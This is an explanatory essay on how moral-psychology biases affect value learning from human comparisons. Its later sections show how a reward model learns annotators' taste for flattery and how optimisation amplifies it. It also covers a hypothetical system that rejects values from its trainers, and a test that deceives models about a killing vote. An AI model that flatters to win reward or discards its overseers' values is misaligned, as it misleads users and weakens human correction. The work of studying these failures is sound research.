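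A larger review also suggests that the effects are modest. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive and negative wording affects moral judgements. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The corrected effect would turn an even split into roughly 59–41.

However, the 80% figure is probably too high. Most of these experiments showed each version to different people, so they measure only the net change. If some people moved against the trend in the car experiment, as many as 46% could have changed their answer, even though the gap was only 22 percentage points. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that designs of this kind cannot accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and they tested the same people under different framings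 instead. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that framing can also change how strongly people hold an intuition, even when their verdict stays the same. An intuition that never changes can also be wrong. But most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas, and Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday questions on which people have firm views.

Her survey also contains two results that are awkward for the view that principles should override judgements about particular cases. In one experiment, 32% of participants opposed diverting the trolley after seeing the cases in one order and 68% after the reverse order, while opposition to pushing the man changed only from 76% to 80%. That experiment had only 25 people per order, but another found the same pattern. Judged by stability, the intuition Singer wants to discard would therefore do better than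 the one he wants to keep. The second result is that order also affects agreement with general principles, so if framing effects create a need for confirmation, principles need it too. In the 2012 study of professional philosophers, 62% of one group agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect after seeing the cases in one order, but only 46% did after the other.

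### Reasons to trust the case

Particularists hold that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, distinguishes two kinds of principle. An example of an absolute principle is that breaking a promise is always wrong, and an example of a contributory one is that breaking a promise always counts against an action, though other features may outweigh it. Dancy thinks moral judgement needs neither kind, because a feature that is a reason for an action in one case can be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

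He argues that reasons outside ethics also work this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest. Candour may vary in the same way. The truth of a remark is normally a reason to make it, but at a funeral, a cruel remark about the dead may be worse for being true.

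On this view, an experienced judge knows many ways a feature can matter, as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and". She compares a difficult case with simpler ones to see how a feature might matter in it. The annotator's belief in candour could then summarise what has mattered among her friends and colleagues, but have no authority over how a chatbot should treat an anxious stranger.

The annotator can defend her pick with a less radical view. W. D. Ross held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, always carry some weight, although no formula settles what to do when they conflict. She could also say that candour always counts in a reply's favour but that kindness sometimes counts for more. Some considerations do seem to count the same way in every case. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, gives the example of causing suffering to a non-rational being, which seems always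 to count against an action.

Particularism also makes biased choices easy to excuse, since anyone can claim that tone mattered this time. Dancy's method of comparing cases gives a partial check. If the annotator thinks warmth mattered because the user sounded fragile, she should be able to explain why it mattered less, or just as much, for a user who sounded confident.

Frances Kamm gives priority to particular judgements. She constructs long series of hypothetical cases that differ in small ways, and advises philosophers to look for a complex principle that fits all their judgements rather than dismiss a judgement merely because it conflicts with a simple one. In the loop case, for example, she distinguishes diverting the trolley because it will hit the man from diverting it in order to hit him. This distinction could be a discovery or an elaborate defence of a gut reaction. Her method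 can't settle which, because it assumes that such reactions are mostly sound.

A stronger reason to trust particular reactions is that a person's principles may be terrible. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the chapter of Mark Twain's novel in which Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has never questioned the principles of rural Missouri, so he believes he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and he sets off in a canoe to report him. Every argument he can think of favours turning Jim in. Miss Watson has done Huck no harm, and Jim even plans to steal his own children from a man Huck doesn't know. Huck has only a feeling against doing it. His resolve weakens when Jim calls him the only friend he has, and he feels sick when Jim adds that he is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. When two men hunting runaways ask about the man on his raft,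 Huck tells them the man is white, and he puts this down to his own weakness.

If a learner had corrected Huck's choices to fit his stated values, it would have sent Jim back into slavery. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who acted on his principles despite whatever sympathy he had. Himmler described the murder of millions as a heavy burden and praised his men for carrying it out while remaining "decent fellows".

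Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. James Montmarquet argues that Huck does not, because he does not believe he ought to help Jim, and *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this view. But we do not have to settle that dispute to think that Huck's reaction was a better guide than his conscience.

Bennett doesn't claim that sympathy is always the better guide. If a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor, she might be wrong to give in to pity and keep the doctor away. Readers side with Huck partly because they already reject slavery, but Huck had no principle against it. His story shows that a sincere principle can be worse than the reaction it condemns, but it doesn't give someone in his position a way to tell when that is the case.

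### Whether people overstate their ideals

The annotator's picks might also be a more accurate description of what she cares about than her belief in candour. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Far Values* that people give basic values too much weight when they think about distant matters. He observes that they attend mostly to practical constraints when deciding what to have for lunch, but mostly to values when forming opinions about national policy. If they get the balance about right for lunch, then either values matter much more in distant choices or people exaggerate them there. Hanson sees no good reason why values should matter more, so he concludes that people exaggerate them. He expects the most damage where everyone shares the value, and thinks this is why societies buy too much medicine, education and defence.

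The assumption about lunch is open to doubt. One commenter objected that there would be fewer addicts if people struck a good balance in near choices. There are also reasons to give values more weight in distant choices. Many constraints that are fixed today can change over ten years, and a policy for chatbots affects millions of people, so whoever sets it should perhaps look beyond the awkwardness of one conversation. Since the largest test found little sign that distance makes people think more abstractly, Hanson's argument depends mainly on his everyday examples. The argument is still a useful warning that the annotator may not have considered how many writers would give up after a frank reply.

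People may also overstate their values to make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The clearest evidence is about what people say they do. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared American polls with counts of people in church and estimated that actual attendance was about half of what people reported. Values are harder to check because there is no similar count to compare them with. In 1997, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues compared people's stated values with their scores on a standard measure of social desirability. The two were related, but the team concluded that this mostly reflected real differences in what people valued, and only partly a wish to look good.

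Someone who exaggerates how often she goes to church may still think that she ought to go. Her exaggeration is better evidence that she follows the standard less than she claims than evidence that she doesn't hold it. The wish for approval can affect choices too, if an annotator picks the reply she expects a supervisor to like. Social desirability is therefore a reason to doubt how strongly people hold the values they state, but a weaker reason to let a conflicting choice overrule those values.

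### Revising both

John Rawls gave neither judgements nor principles permanent priority. In a 1951 paper and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed testing principles against considered judgements, meaning those that people make under conditions that favour good judgement. In the book, he excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In the paper, he also excludes judgements that people reach by consciously applying a principle, since these could not test that principle independently.

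A person then works towards reflective equilibrium, in which her judgements and principles fit together:

1. She collects her considered judgements about particular cases.
2. She looks for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep.
4. She applies the revised principles to new cases and repeats the process until nothing needs to change.

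Rawls compared this to science, where researchers sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory. Singer thinks the comparison fails because a scientific theory has to explain the observations, and researchers need some explanation of why an observation is wrong before they reject it. The purpose of a moral theory, in his view, is to guide what people do, and it could be correct even if it contradicted every common moral judgement.

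He also objects that people who share an error can make it fully consistent with their principles. Many people in Huck's Missouri judged that slaves were property, and their principles about property supported that judgement. Rawls's conditions might even have excluded the one judgement that conflicted with those principles, because Huck was upset and hesitant when he protected Jim.

Norman Daniels and others reply that the process should also include background theories and facts, such as where the judgements came from. In this "wide" reflective equilibrium, the Missourians would have to consider that slave owners profited from their beliefs and that enslaved people risked their lives to escape. The process would also include debunking arguments and framing experiments. Singer accepts a version wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but thinks this version is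 close to vacuous because the judgements no longer constrain the theory much. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium partly by examining the method Singer uses in *Practical Ethics*.

Singer's objection has some force, since telling people to consider everything does not tell them what to conclude. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* describes an imagined reasoner working through the trolley problem. The reasoner adopts the rule against using people, suspects that this rule is a rationalisation of an evolved reaction, suspects the same of the concern for saving more people, and then asks why reasoning should be more trustworthy than emotion. Another person could stop at a different point in this process and reach a different conclusion.

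But every method can preserve the errors it starts with. Someone who derives all her judgements from a single principle will keep any error in that principle, and has fewer chances to notice it. Wide reflective equilibrium at least requires people to look at evidence about their own errors. However, it takes time, and an annotator may have only a minute for each comparison.

### Candour and equal patients

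Someone who puts principles first would discard the annotator's choice of the flattering reply if tone caused it, because a pleasant tone doesn't make advice better. That premise is too simple for an annotator who also values kindness. Someone who puts cases first would keep the choice and conclude that candour matters less with fragile strangers. That conclusion is premature, because she might have chosen the pleasant reply whoever was asking.

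To revise both, she would first ask whether she had been rushed or had missed that the criticisms were accurate. She would then imagine the same replies to a confident user. If she still preferred flattery, kindness to a fragile person would not explain her choice, and she would have good reason to drop that choice. If she switched to the frank reply, she could keep a narrower version of her judgement, that fragile users need gentler treatment. Neither result commits her to telling a user that a flawed story is ready. She would probably want a third reply, not offered in the comparison, that kindly names both problems.

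In the experiment on medical aid, nearly everyone treated 100 women and 100 men as equally valuable, but most then chose to help the women. Here the three approaches largely agree. The principle of equal worth favours neither group. A particularist would need a reason why the patients' sex mattered, and the projects were otherwise identical. Someone using reflective equilibrium would keep the principle and perhaps add a rule for ties, such as flipping a coin, because the principle alone doesn't determine whom to help.

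The approaches lead to different conclusions about favouring children over adults. Evolution surely helps to explain why people want to protect children, so a debunker might dismiss this preference along with the reaction to the push. But people can also defend it on the grounds that children have more years to lose, which is the kind of independent support Sinnott-Armstrong asks for. A person who accepts this defence should revise her value from "every patient counts the same" to one that considers remaining years, and check whether she can accept what the new value implies for patients of 30 and 60.

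### What debunking implies for value alignment

These disputes affect which values an AI system should follow. Dale and Saad argue that developers must address debunking arguments whatever target they choose, and that even an argument of doubtful soundness can reasonably lower someone's confidence in a value. If the target is what people would prefer with full information, that information includes where their values came from. If it is some combination of everyone's preferences, debunking might lead developers to exclude preferences that come from hostility to outsiders, or to include beings whom people had ignored out of prejudice. Telling a system to follow "whatever the true moral theory is" doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement, and the most sweeping debunking arguments apply to it too.

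How much this matters depends on how wrong the values are. If they are roughly right but a little parochial, a system that followed them might fall short of the ideal but still do fairly well. If they are badly wrong, following them could be a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than people already cause by acting on them.

A system that responds to debunking arguments could also go wrong. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject prejudice against animals because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might seek out arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. It might also distrust any value it got from human trainers, knowing that people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Hiding the arguments from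 it is unlikely to work, because a capable system could reconstruct them from premises scattered through its training data.

They conclude that a system should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous system safe. Overseers can correct excessive caution later if the system lets them.

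Dale and Saad doubt that RLHF on everyday tasks would teach a system to handle debunking arguments, since most people have no training in them. Developers could collect feedback on these arguments specifically, but experts disagree about the right answers. Dale and Saad think it would be better to use RLHF to train a system to ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. Developers would then rely less on getting the values right in advance, although the human who approves the action may have the same biases as the annotators.

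Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when there is a high level of agreement. A small test might use three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges actions by duties and rules) and a defender of common-sense morality. The tester would give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has a debunking explanation, then ask them to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The models would not know that the person is hypothetical. The test succeeds if at least one votes against. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach suits situations where waiting is safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. Another risk is that three copies of one model may have learned the same mistakes from the same training text, which would make their agreement weak evidence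 that an action is right.

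## What a learner infers from biased choices

How much these biases matter for value learning depends on how a learner uses the biased choices. Suppose flattery sways the annotator and her colleagues. Their choices then follow v + λf, where v is how good a reply is by their own standards, f is how flattering it is, and λ is how strongly flattery sways them.

### More data makes the learner surer

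The frank reply to the short story has a value of 1.0 and contains no flattery, while the flattering reply has a value of 0.6 and contains one unit of flattery. With λ = 0.7, the annotators choose as if the replies were worth 1.0 and 1.3. The standard choice model with β = 1 then gives the frank reply a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.3)), or about 43%. If flattery didn't affect their choices, the annotators would choose the frank reply about 60% of the time.

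A learner that fits the standard model has no term for flattery, so it attributes the whole difference to value. It estimates that the flattering reply is better by 0.3, when by the annotators' own standards it is worse by 0.4. The learner gets the order right only if the frank reply wins a majority by luck, which becomes less likely with more data. The chance is about one in twenty with 100 comparisons and about one in a million with 1,000.

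Random error is much less harmful than bias. If the annotators had no bias but answered at random 10% of the time, the learner would estimate the frank reply's advantage at about 0.36 instead of 0.4, but more data would still increase its confidence in the correct order.

The bias reverses the order only if λ exceeds 0.4, the real difference in value. If λ were 0.3, the frank reply would still win about 52% of the time, and the learner would only underestimate its lead. The order can also reverse when only some annotators are biased. If some had a λ of 0.7 and the others had no bias, the flattering reply would win overall once the biased group made up more than about 57% of annotators.

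### When the system searches for high scores

So far the mistake concerns two replies that somebody has already written. A developer who trains a model against the learned scores is looking for new replies that score even higher. Suppose each extra unit of flattery crowds out some useful criticism and lowers a reply's value by 0.4:

| Flattery | Value to the annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
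| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.9 |

A reply with two units of flattery scores 1.6, above the frank reply's 1.0, though it is worth only 0.2. When an annotator wrongly picks the flattering reply from the original pair, the loss is 0.4. A system that searches as far as the third row loses 0.8 and has no reason, based on the scores, to stop there.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down. Suppose a model is equally likely at first to give a reply with no flattery, one unit or two. Full training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescales the results to sum to one. With a penalty weight of 1, the model gives the most flattering reply about 44% of the time, and the average value of its replies falls from 0.6 to 0.52. With a weight of 0.1, it gives that reply about 95% of the time. The average score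 rises from 1.3 in the starting model to 1.58, while the average value falls to 0.22.

The calculation assumes that the reward model extends the pattern to amounts of flattery that no annotator has seen. Real annotators might find two units of flattery cloying, in which case a developer could correct the error by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's replies. But if λ is still 0.7 at that level, annotators would pick the very flattering reply over the frank one about 65% of the time, and the new data would reinforce the error.

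Experiments support the general pattern, though not for this particular bias. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained other reward models on its judgements. As they optimised harder against the trained models, the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell, even though the trained models' own scores kept rising. The errors came from imperfect learning, since the stand-in was correct by definition. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make a related point about robots and game-playing agents. Some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, so nobody can guarantee good performance without knowing where the system will operate.

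### One set of choices, many explanations

An obvious remedy is to give the learner a term for flattery. The developer could ask annotators to compare two versions of a reply that make the same points, one flattering and one plain. With λ = 0.7, the flattering version wins about 67% of the time, and the learner can work out that a unit of flattery raises the log-odds of a reply being chosen by 0.7.

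But the learner can't work out from the choices how much of the 0.7 is bias. If flattery adds nothing to a reply's value, all of it is bias, and the flattering reply to the story is worth 0.6. If people are right to like flattery, none of it is bias, and the reply is worth 1.3. If encouragement does the writer some good, and 0.2 of the 0.7 is real value, the reply is worth 0.8. All three accounts predict the same choices in every comparison. The frank reply is worth more than the flattering one only if less than 0.4 of the 0.7 is real value, and the learner can't find out whether it is from any number of further comparisons.

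Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons of video clips, describes the general difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" version of value learning assumes unlimited computing power and complete data about how the annotator would behave in any situation. It is still hard because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes, and a system meant to do better than she does must identify which of her choices are mistakes.

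### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a mathematical version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to find a planner and a reward function that would together produce it.

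Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit a person's observed behaviour. For every reward function, some planner turns it into that behaviour, even if it is only the planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person did. The proof takes one line, but the consequence is serious. Whatever a system does, the person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which the system falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible system would.

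Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. Two different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but a learner can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The new ambiguity remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

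This would not worry most statisticians much. Countless curves fit any set of points, and people cope by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In the annotator's case, they would look like this:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her picks | What a system would conclude |
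|---|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and her clicks are a reflex | No reply is better than any other |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she picks, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she clicks | The flattering reply is best |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she picks, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly irrational and hates everything she clicks | Whatever she rejects is best |

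A fourth explanation starts from the intended one, in which she values candour and flattery sways her. It reverses the sign of the reward, so she hates candour, and it reverses the planner, so she pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same.

To compare these explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument then has four steps:

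1. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a small addition to become a program for the behaviour. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has a program for the behaviour can produce each of the pairs in the table by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 for whatever she does and 0 otherwise".
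3. The pairs in the table are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. The intended explanation has to contain much more, including how strongly each bias acts in each situation, so it is probably longer.

They prove the third step, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the intended one. They argue for the fourth step but call it a conjecture.

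They argue for this on the grounds that judgements of rationality involve a great deal of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each individual. Different people would also write different accounts. When Slovic and Tversky presented the Allais gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. An explanation of the annotator's picks that depends on who wrote it contains information that isn't in the picks.

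Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated rewards, doesn't exclude them either, because in each pair in the table one half contains nearly all the complexity and the other is trivial.

Knowing how a person reaches a choice might reveal more about their values than the choice alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These motives are opposites in this game, but they lead to the same move. Someone who could observe the procedure in her brain might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.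 But they would need to know what each part of the procedure represents, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

### What a normative assumption adds

People infer one another's preferences and often agree on what they are. If a friend calls a bet in poker when she should have folded, we don't conclude that she wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them.

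One such assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which excludes the perfectly irrational annotator and the reversed explanation. Another is that people want something, which excludes the annotator with no preferences. Neither assumption excludes the annotator who wants exactly what she clicks, the explanation closest to what RLHF assumes. To exclude it, someone has to add the assumption that flattery contributes little or nothing to how good feedback is. The learner can then treat the 0.7 in the comparison of flattering and plain versions as a measurement of bias and subtract it.

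Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, connects the problem to David Hume's observation that facts alone do not entail what ought to be, and concludes that more behavioural data cannot settle which of the possible reasons led to a choice. This seems too pessimistic. If an annotator wants to choose on the basis of true beliefs, and changes her pick on learning that the criticisms are accurate, she had probably misunderstood. The assumption that she wants this does not come from the data, but hardly anybody would dispute it, and it makes the data much more useful.

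The result applies to a learner that assumes nothing except that simple explanations are better. No developer builds such a learner, so the result is less damaging than it first appears. The standard choice model, for example, already makes an assumption about the planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that choice data can't confirm such an assumption, so a reward model that predicts held-out picks perfectly could still have the wrong values.

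A language model also relies on normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake. It takes them from the many human judgements it has read, so they are probably better than a bare preference for short programs, but they also reflect the writers' disagreements and biases.

### Inferring the bias and the preference together

One way to make the assumptions explicit is to write down a particular bias and let the learner estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay. If the multiple is 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. A month earlier, the same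 two sums are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she changes her mind when the day comes.

In one example, a man walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. He heads for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in there instead. His route is strange if he wanted donuts all along, because another donut shop was nearer, but if he wanted the café, he failed to reach it. The behaviour makes sense if he prefers the café but didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be at close range. A person who did foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

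The learner calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise are, given the person's route. In one test, the person ended up at the donut shop twice and once took the longer route to the café. A learner that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because the detour suggests that they were avoiding temptation.

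They then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café. This agrees with the learner, but the margin of error includes an even split. Their other experiments show more clearly how people reason. When 120 participants knew that the walker had gone to the café before and knew the area well, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who lacked this background, more often suggested that he didn't know about the nearer shop or liked the second one better. Like the learner, people evidently use what else they know to choose between bias, belief and taste as explanations.

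Comparing the learner with people is reasonable when nobody has an independent record of what the walker wants, but the learner is then right only by the standard of shared human intuitions. The model also makes the normative assumption that the walker's preference at a distance is the real one and the pull of the nearby donut is a distortion. Robin Hanson might say the opposite, since he thinks people exaggerate their values when they consider distant matters.

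A similar model for the annotator would include λ and treat flattery as a temptation. It could explain why she picks pleasant replies while she works but asks blunt friends to read her own stories. But someone has to think to include flattery in the model. If her picks also depend on length or confident phrasing and the model has no term for these, the learner will attribute their effects to something else.

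### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to learn the planner itself. In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A learner that assumes the wrong bias might decide that he enjoys writing through the night, and might even delete his draft so that he can write it again.

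Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning a planner without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They tested two methods, each with a further assumption. In the first, the learner is given what the person wants in some of the tasks, so that it can estimate her biases there and allow for them in the others. In the second, it is given none of this information, and they assumed instead that she is close to rational. This method starts with a neural network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit her behaviour.

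They tested both methods on simulated people who moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some of these were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The team measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
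|---|---|
| Learn the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn the bias with no assumption of rationality | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore did better than assuming the wrong one, as long as the learner had a starting point. The version in the last row comes close to the situation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do on new grids. For a perfectly rational person, it predicted 72% of moves, against 64% for the version that started close to rational.

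The neural network was also a poor substitute for exact calculation. When a simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward and the learned planners to about 87%. Even when the person had a bias but no random noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias usually did better than a planner that learned it. But the exact planner failed badly with some of the simulated people whose choices were noisy, collecting less than 9% of the maximum reward for two of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers would need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything, at least until learned planners improved.

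For annotation, known rewards could come from questions with checkable answers. A developer could measure how often a flattering tone leads annotators to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, then apply the same λ to feedback on short stories. This assumes that flattery influences annotators equally in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different domains. It seems especially doubtful here, since annotators who can check the facts can rely on more than tone.

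### Using the people who do not switch

Some economists look for people the bias does not affect instead of modelling the bias. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission, compared with 65% when they have to opt out. The default changes the answers of a quarter of the customers, but each customer faces only one version, so nobody can tell directly which customers these are.

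Goldin and Reck show that the company can still learn something if four assumptions hold:

1. The default makes no difference to what customers really want.
2. The company assigns customers to the two versions at random, or as good as.
3. Customers who would give the same answer under both versions really do prefer that answer.
4. The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody gives permission only when it is not the default.

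The 40% who opt in went against the default, so they must want to share their data. The 35% who opt out went against the other default, so they must not want to. Together they are the 75% of customers whose answers do not depend on the version, and 40 out of 75, or about 53%, of them prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

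To narrow this range, an analyst has to say how the people who switch differ from those who don't. The analyst can compare people with similar characteristics and assume that switching is unrelated to preference among them. Another option is to find something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily people follow the default but not what they want. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to pension plans in which some employees were enrolled automatically and others had to sign up. A sizeable majority of the employees whose choice did not depend on the default preferred to enrol.

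The fourth assumption is easy to underestimate. Suppose 20% of people always choose A, 10% always choose B, 35% choose A only under the first version, and 35% choose A only under the second. A then gets 55% of the choices under each version. But if everyone who switches actually prefers B, then 80% of people prefer B.

A developer could apply this approach to the order in which two replies appear, since hardly anyone thinks order is a reason to prefer one of them. The approach is harder to apply to flattery, because the developer would have to assume that tone doesn't affect which reply is really better. Like any test of consistency, it also misses mistakes that people make however the choice is presented, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge.

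### How accurate the model of the judge must be

Any model of human bias will be wrong to some extent, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one on this question.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of the person, a true model can exist that differs arbitrarily little from the assumed one but leads the learner to a very large error about the reward. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour only in tiny regions around the actions that the learner happened to observe.

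The encouraging result excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person never goes from liking an option more to liking it less as its reward rises. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under this condition, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers that limit. Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated biases and on data from ten people who steered a lunar lander in a computer game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. As the team made the assumed model more like the real players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

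The flattery example meets the condition as long as the rewards stay within limits. A learner that ignores flattery misjudges the difference between the two replies by 0.7. If it allows for half of the real effect, with λ = 0.35, the error falls to 0.35, and it correctly puts the frank reply ahead by 0.05. Partial knowledge of a bias therefore helps. But a limit on the size of the error doesn't guarantee that the learner ranks the replies correctly, which matters for a system that picks the best reply. Hong and colleagues also assume that the choices would identify a single true reward if the learner had the right model of the person. A developer can therefore use their result to work out how much she gains by improving her model, but not to check whether it has improved.

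Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, report that a bias can even help a learner infer what someone wants, if the learner knows about the bias. They simulated people with several kinds of bias, partly because experimenters cannot assign biases to real people and have no independent record of what real people want. In one example, a rational driver merging into traffic does the same thing whether or not she likes speed, so an observer cannot learn this preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in her lane. In small randomly generated problems, every type of bias was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, except one modelled on people's attitudes to gains and losses.

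A known bias can also reveal how much better the annotator considers one reply than another. Suppose she makes no random errors. If she were also immune to flattery, she would always pick the frank reply, and the learner would know only that it was better, not by how much. If flattery affects her with a known strength of 0.7, a developer can gradually add it to the other reply without changing that reply's content. She switches when the amount of flattery, f, reaches about 0.57, so the difference in value is 0.7 × 0.57, or about 0.4.

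When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, it did much worse, and sometimes it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct for flattery, provided flattery is the bias affecting the choices.

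### Whether a system with human biases would be safe enough

Some people accept all of this but doubt that it matters much. They argue that if RLHF teaches a system biased human values, the system will be about as biased as the people who trained it, and such people run hospitals and bring up children without causing catastrophes. In their view, the system would not have the values its trainers would reach after long reflection, but it would keep them safe while they worked out what those values are, perhaps with its help.

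This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI systems must have perfect values to be of any use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a short story and gets a slightly flattering answer is not harmed much, and can also ask a friend. Even Spizzirri, who thinks fixed specifications of value cannot give robust alignment, considers them often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

A system trained on biased choices may become more biased than its trainers. An annotator who prefers a little flattery still has other commitments, and would probably tell a friend the truth if she were about to give up her job because of one kind remark about her novel. The system is guided only by what the reward model learned from the annotator's choices, and it searches for replies that the reward model scores highly. In the earlier table, the loss from the annotators' mistake is 0.4, while the loss from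 the system's is 0.8 or more. The outcome depends on how hard the system optimises and on whether the reward model has also learned the commitments that would stop the annotator from flattering the friend.

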